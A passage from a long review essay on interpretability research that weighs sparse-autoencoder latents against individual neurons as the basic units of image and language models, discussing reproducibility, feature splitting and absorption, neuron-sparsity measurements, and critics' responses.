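which peaks halfway between them. If the neurons' responses overlap, a latent can thus detect an orientation that no neuron prefers simply by adding two neurons together. Gorton's results show that the layer contains information about the missing orientations. To show that the network uses these particular directions, a researcher would have to trace them to later neurons, such as those for circles, or remove them and measure the effect.

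Gorton's autoencoder also split some polysemantic neurons. Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder represented it mainly with three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the latent for both was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. That latent's maximum activation fell, while those of the other two rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the learned features depend on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

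Splitting a neuron into two features does not prove that it had two meanings, because the autoencoder can also use the activity of other neurons to separate inputs. Even if the cat-and-car neuron detects only V shapes, fur and metal would activate different neighboring neurons, so a clean split would not show whether the neuron has one meaning or two.

Gorton describes the paper as a "very early report" that offers examples rather than a systematic defense. Gorton also assumed that each feature would stay within one branch, but autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b found many features spread over several. Even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the problem affects the main result less than it affects other features.

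### Animals in the middle layers

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the work to mixed4a through mixed4e, the layers that contain the essay's two troublesome examples. Bozoukov trained TopK autoencoders on whole layers, with 16 latents per neuron and 32 latents active at a time, so a layer of 512 neurons had 8,192 latents.

Latents concentrated in the 5 × 5 branches of mixed4b to mixed4e mostly responded to animals. Those in mixed4b responded to particular poses or positions, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. Color features in mixed4d drew heavily on a 1 × 1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a small circuit in which latents for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a latent for animal faces in mixed4c. That latent feeds latents for dogs' legs and fluffy white fur. The first step resembles the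 dog head circuit in "Zoom In", where separate pathways for the two directions also come together.

The similarity is encouraging because the researcher found a familiar pattern using different units. But the study presents selected examples and gives no error rates for the circuit. The evidence for specialization is also weaker than it looks. About 40% of the animal-face latent's norm came from the 5 × 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. If "norm" means ordinary vector length, a direction spread evenly over all 512 neurons would have √(64/512), or 35%, of its length there.

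Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov examined the cat-and-car neuron or the car circuit. The best-known objections to the first claim therefore remain untested with sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed to answer those objections.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) learned directions in a different way and divided the same network differently. It trained a dictionary on mixed3b to predict how the layer would respond to 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image. The dictionary's latents fell into clear families, such as curves and lines, which largely matched those the OpenAI team had proposed. A standard autoencoder on the same layer separated the families less clearly. The new method also captured the fact that a line looks the same after half a turn but a curve only after a full one. These results support the essay's description of the layer,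 but they make the family look at least as natural a unit as the single direction.

### Does the meaning come from the network or the method?

A sparse autoencoder produces a full set of directions for any network. Finding meaningful directions supports the claim in "Zoom In" only if the same method would not find them just as easily elsewhere.

Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling their language model's weights. The autoencoder then found many latents for single words or word pieces, but few other interpretable ones. They also argue that a latent's effects on the model's output are independent evidence, because the autoencoder is not trained on those effects.

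Later controls were less reassuring. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders for language models with ones in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random. The restricted versions did almost as well on standard tests:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
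| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These versions could still learn a good deal. In one of the strongest, each decoder direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, and the encoder could learn freely. So although the comparison shows that high scores, including those for causal edits, are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

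Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all the directions when every feature was equally common. An autoencoder can therefore find the right directions under favorable conditions, but it can also reconstruct activations well without finding most of them.

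Reproducibility is a better test of an autoencoder's latents than automatic explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Automatic methods could often explain latents from the random copy, but few of those latents reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder, while many from the real model did. At least some of the directions that autoencoders learn therefore reflect what the network learned.

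Gorton and Bozoukov report no such controls for InceptionV1. The curve detectors are unlikely to be an accident of interpretation, because their responses to drawn curves closely follow those of known neurons. A comparison with a randomly weighted InceptionV1 would be especially useful for the animal latents.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if latents reflect the network, they may not be its basic units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines canonical units as unique (there is only one correct set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (no member divides into smaller parts).

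To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so they must have carried information it had missed. One responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Larger dictionaries reduced the error but never eliminated it:

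| Latents | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Setting the layer's activations to zero does enormous damage, and the last column shows how much of that damage the reconstruction avoids. The measure is lenient because the damage is so large. The results are worse on squared error. Making the dictionary 128 times larger still left 42% of the original error, and the last doubling in size removed very little. Nobody knows whether the remaining error consists of rare features, curved representations or something that directions cannot describe.

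Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely, which is known as feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. The next size up had three, and a larger one had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. On this view, splitting is not troubling, because larger dictionaries show the same set in more detail.

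Larger dictionaries also combine features, which is a problem for this reply. In an example from Lewis Smith, "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have a strength of 1. Separate latents for them incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while a single latent for "blue square" incurs 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty favors the combined latent even if the network represents color and shape separately.

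Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first and found signs that the first one's latents can be broken down into more basic ones. The second autoencoder described 49,152 latents using 2,304 of its own, about four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

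This is good evidence that many latents share simpler components, but weaker evidence that the latents consist entirely of them, since the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest of the Einstein direction might be specific to Einstein. The second autoencoder is also trained to find sparse descriptions, so there is no more reason to consider its parts atomic than the original latents.

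Another distortion, called absorption, makes a latent look purer than it is. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general latent for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". If the specific latent's direction already includes information about the first letter, activating the general latent as well would only increase the penalty. The general latent then does not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L. A researcher who looked only at the words that activate the general latent would not notice the exception.

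### Dictionaries from different random starts

Uniqueness fails if two equally good training runs produce different features. In an early test, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two random seeds and found training robust to the change of seed. Paulo and Belrose later found that only 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across runs. They attribute the earlier finding of robustness partly to smaller dictionaries and a different autoencoder design. On the small model Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42% of their features. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so any single run misses features that a person would recognize.

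Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can fix the inconsistency. With TopK autoencoders on a language model, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions from different runs. They also cite a theorem that the dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if every input uses at most k features, the reconstruction is perfect, and no two combinations of k features produce the same activations.

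The theorem also needs enough suitable examples. For m latents with k active, the number it guarantees to be enough is

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from m)²

With only 1,000 latents and 10 active, the formula gives about 7 × 10⁴⁷ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since Song and colleagues recovered 16 artificial features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples, where the formula gives 940,800. But real autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem does not guarantee that their features are unique.

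The average similarity can also be 0.80 when many features fail to recur. For example, it would be 0.80 if two thirds of the latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.4. This may explain part of the disagreement with Paulo and Belrose, who counted matches above 0.7.

The two groups also disagree about which design is more stable. TopK did better in the artificial tests by Song and colleagues, but Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the older design more stable in GPT-2, where fewer than 1% of its latents almost never recurred across runs, compared with 5% to 12% for TopK. With more training, the unstable share for TopK leveled off at about 8%. However, the older design reconstructed the activations less accurately at similar sparsity.

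The best defense of this unit is that the latents that recur across training runs carry most of the useful information. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Researchers can therefore get a fairly reproducible set of directions, although the set still depends on the dictionary size and design they choose.

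*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the latents with the largest shares of the total activation on an input were harder to interpret than the others and more likely to duplicate one another. The study measured these shares across hundreds of autoencoders for language models. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the total, although the dictionaries had thousands of latents. In some, they accounted for over 30%.

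Most evaluations give every latent equal weight, so thousands of clear but minor latents can hide a few unclear ones that matter much more. Stronger sparsity may make this worse, since the dominant latents usually had a larger share when sparsity was stronger. Zhang and Wang leave open whether sparsity divides activations into finer units or only concentrates them in fewer latents. If it mostly concentrates them, a sparser dictionary could look more like a list of fundamental features while explaining less of what the network does.

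## Single neurons as the unit in later networks

A network's neurons are the same whoever examines them, unlike the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. If most neurons were understandable, researchers would not have to choose directions. But by the end of 2023, many language model researchers had given up on single neurons as the unit, partly because of two very low scores.

### The scores of 2023

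In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. It then used the explanation to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in a set of texts, some of which the researchers had picked because they activated the neuron strongly. By the project's most generous measure, Cammarata recalls, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, meaning that the guesses accounted for roughly half or more of the variation in their real activations. With random texts alone, the share of interpretable neurons fell to 0.2%.

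The other score comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that neurons are the most natural units of computation in a network but not natural units for people to understand.

Both results were evidence against the working practice of "Zoom In", but they also depended on the tools and models used. A poor explanation could mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find it. Anthropic's model was an extreme case, because its 512 neurons had to represent everything in its training text. A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons in dozens of layers might use them differently.

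### InceptionV1 with a newer design

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a V detector and the dog neurons as pose detectors. Cammarata also returns to the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. According to 高, the usual estimate was 5%.

Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer techniques for helping deep layers learn. In this version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable, and Cammarata finds the rest of the network broadly legible too. Cammarata's explanation is that faults in the original design made the later layers "overflow", and weak visualization methods made their neurons look even less coherent than they were.

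Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons makes single neurons respond to unrelated things, the smallest versions should have the most neurons like this. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, so a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had many neurons for specific cars. This counts against the explanation of polysemantic neurons in "Zoom In", at least in this network. It does not refute the toy models of 2022, which also left out less important features when features often occurred together.

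The figure of 99% to 100% depends on a judgement about what is easily interpretable. It also covers only the last layer, which feeds directly into 1,000 categories that already have names. The original network had the same advantage, though, so the improvement still needs an explanation.

Better tools may account for part of it, because the early estimate relied on older visualizations. 高 reports that the original InceptionV1 also became much easier to read with the new method. Cammarata, however, says that the original design still produces messy deep layers when retrained. To separate the two causes, raters could judge both versions with the same method, without knowing which was which. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found newer networks no easier to understand than InceptionV1, which is some evidence against a general effect of newer designs.

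### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and it can then start responding to things related to those. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

In one example from images, a neuron that first responds only to yellow rapeseed flowers may come to respond to other yellow things because of their color, round things because of their shape, dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

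The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper on neurons in a model trained on images and text. Cammarata had not then watched neurons develop during training. More recently, Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and saw them grow into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

Recursive generalization and superposition make different predictions about which meanings share a neuron. In superposition, a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings would barely help people guess the others. If neurons grow by branching, it should help. Researchers could test this by showing people one meaning and five candidates for another, four of them taken from unrelated neurons. If branching is right, people should choose correctly much more than 20% of the time. The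 test would also guard against people inventing connections after the fact.

### What a pole is

Cammarata's main figure for language models counts "poles" instead of neurons. Many recent language models use SwiGLU neurons, which calculate two weighted sums of their input, g and u, and combine them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ). SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. It therefore works like a gate, while u can make the activation positive or negative:

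| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector **w** and adds the result to the residual stream. The neuron's poles are the two signs of its activation. The positive pole adds a multiple of **w**, and the negative pole adds a multiple of −**w**. In InceptionV1, by contrast, ReLU lets only the positive pole reach the next layer.

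The last two rows of the table show that a nearly closed gate still lets small values through, and these may matter too. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) found that, in a group of entangled neurons, models use negative inputs to SiLU or a similar activation function specifically to handle syntax. An analysis of only the strongest activations could miss this.

Counting poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects on later layers, but it also produces higher figures. If every neuron uses both poles and 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons with two such poles is between 80% and 90%. Even those neurons may do two unrelated things, as in the earlier example of a number that is positive for cats and negative for cars.

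### The 90% estimate

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. The results were similar in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

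Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for counting a response. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting the weak responses gives both neurons more jobs, though related ones. The Titanic neuron also had some seemingly unrelated jobs, but in many of these cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the automated tool missed because it used only the words before each activation.

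Cammarata considers a single score unimportant but kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted a rough number. In the press, 高's article was headlined with the claim that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, although that figure comes from the last layer of image models.

### Circuits made of neurons

Even a neuron with a clear meaning may have little effect on what a model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore started from a behavior, subject-verb agreement, and measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for it. The study used pairs of openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how much the model preferred "are" to "is". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

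For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributed to this preference. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. The main score was

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

where each term is the strength of the preference, and the baseline sets every neuron to its average. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 0 at the baseline and 4.8 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.96. They also averaged out only the circuit's neurons, which should destroy the preference if the circuit contains everything that matters.

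About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute the apparent advantage of autoencoders in earlier studies to two choices. Those studies compared latents with the outputs of MLP blocks, where the weights have already mixed the neurons together, instead of with the neurons themselves. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. Most earlier work also used a noisier way of estimating contributions, and a newer method closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents.

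In a second case, the model had to find the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons mapped the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

These results show that neurons are good enough units for tracing some behaviors. They do not show that each neuron has only one function, since a neuron that helps with verbs might respond to something unrelated in other texts. The sparsity comparison was a tie. The clearest advantage of neurons is that they are parts of the model itself, so they leave no reconstruction error to explain.

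### Predicting what a neuron will do

In the follow-up to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested more directly whether people can describe neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them.

Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran raised its average prediction error, or loss, by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

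Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how its output affected later ones, then grouped similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

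- A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with random text for comparison, and was right 95% of the time.
- Simulated activations based on the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from silencing a neuron, when its activations were strong.
- Texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

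The 95% figure is the easiest of these to reach, because random text rarely resembles what activates a neuron. Even a vague description such as "American places" might separate Colorado from most other text. A better comparison would use passages about Utah or Denver. The 73% figure is more informative because it measures whether the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model. But it applies only to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

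### Judging a neuron by its output

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Some researchers used its output weights instead. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classified neurons by how their input and output weights interact. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output.

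They interpret each neuron's output with the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. It estimates how small changes at one layer affect the final output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Interpreting the output matters because a description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron adds. For example, one neuron adds "John" for both the password tool and the Gospel, but an automated description of what activates it does not mention John.

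Based on these readings, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

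The 1% figure is partly a result of how these neurons work. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so different inputs can change its output direction only by reversing the sign. It is still unclear whether that one vector carries several unrelated concepts, and the answer depends on the J-lens. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in October 2026 that very noisy estimates at some positions can distort the lens's averages, and developed an improved version. If the lens misses a second concept, the neuron will seem to carry fewer concepts than it does.

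A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether such neurons are useful. It selected neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models' behavior with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These results make neurons a practical choice for some tasks, but don't establish that they are the fundamental unit of neural networks.

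### Different counts of "one job"

The figures from 2023 and 2026 look like a rise from 1.7% to 90%, but no two of these studies counted the same thing:

| Study | What it counted | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | Neurons | A short explanation predicts the activations | 1.7% |
| Bricken and colleagues | Neurons in a one-layer model | Score on a 14-point rubric | Median of 0 |
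| Cammarata | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | One mode, or one that dominates causally | Most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled outputs of neurons | Two unrelated concepts added at once | About 1% or less |

The "John" neuron has two unrelated functions if researchers count the subjects that activate it, but only one if they count what it adds. Cammarata counts the "iy" neuron as having one main function with offshoots. In the OpenAI project, the explanation "the letters iy" would have lost points whenever the neuron responded to "do it yourself". More generous definitions therefore explain part of the rise, and better tools and newer models may explain the rest. Researchers would have to apply the same definition and tools to both GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B to find out how much each contributes.

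### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all of their neurons for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

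In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
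| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons matters more than the share for explaining a prediction, because nobody can read through 286,000 neurons, even if each one is clear.

A specific behavior can have a small circuit even when the full prediction depends on a huge number of neurons. Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons in a model about as large as the biggest OLMo, but their circuit only had to preserve the choice between two verb forms. They also kept the other neurons at their averages, which preserved whatever the sentences had in common. The 23-model study set the other neurons to zero and tried to preserve predictions in general.

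inneratom-ai also questions the original measurement. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Once its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%, which is still fairly sparse.

Another objection is that much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models may come from sorting the tokens first. Expert neurons look unusually selective when researchers consider only the tokens that the router sends them, but in these two models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens without the router. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

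None of this tests whether each neuron has a single function, because the number of neurons a model needs doesn't show how easy they are to understand. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### Other objections

The choice of texts may also affect the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations should be most useful in unfamiliar situations, where models may do something unexpected. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests, as a standard, that an explanation should predict more than someone could by just reading the prompt.

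This is a serious gap, since a description can work on ordinary text and fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety. Shone and Dunlap note that researchers had already found in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. The synthetic texts that activated neurons more strongly than a huge collection of ordinary text are some evidence that descriptions work beyond familiar examples. But being able to activate a neuron doesn't show that its description covers everything else that activates it.

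Chris Potts, Jacob Hilton and Neel Nanda were responding to Cammarata's October essay, before the technical papers appeared in November. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. "Hunch" fairly described the 90% estimate, which came from preliminary audits, and Cammarata also called the essay a working hypothesis. The later experiments partly address Potts's criticism, because they tested falsifiable predictions about neurons.

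Hilton's objection that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is a separate issue, because a person can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how 286,000 of them produce one prediction. Hilton also worried that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and Cammarata has since agreed that some readers took its claims too far.

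Nanda's muted reaction fits a position that predates the essay. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, explained that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. They preferred to work directly on safety problems and measure progress with experiments. On this view, cleaner neurons matter only if they help with such problems. Shone and Dunlap's detectors are only modest evidence that they can, because trained classifiers usually did better.

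### Neurons as a special case of directions

Clean neurons fit the first claim as written, because every neuron is a direction. They also make part of the claim easier to test, because researchers can sample neurons and check whether the typical one is meaningful. The 2026 studies suggest that in language models it often is, at least when it responds strongly.

Some studies suggest that neurons are not always sufficient, and that the essay therefore needs its qualification about "other directions". *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this could be another weakness of early designs.

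That explanation does not apply to Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), who studied Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ROTATE, splits the weights of individual neurons into several directions, each of which points strongly to a few words instead of weakly to many. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) requires a basic unit to describe the model's internal activity accurately and to stay clear when the text changes, and finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both conditions.

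The residual stream is also hard to describe without directions other than neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. With 112 neurons per dimension, these vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. The MLP blocks can therefore have clean neurons while the stream between them has superposition, as Linsefors expects.

The modes that Tigges and colleagues describe are harder to reconcile with the first claim. A neuron with two modes adds the same vector in both, but different neurons activate it in each mode, and different neurons use its output. If a feature is anything with a single role in the computation, then each mode is a feature, and direction alone is not enough to tell them apart.
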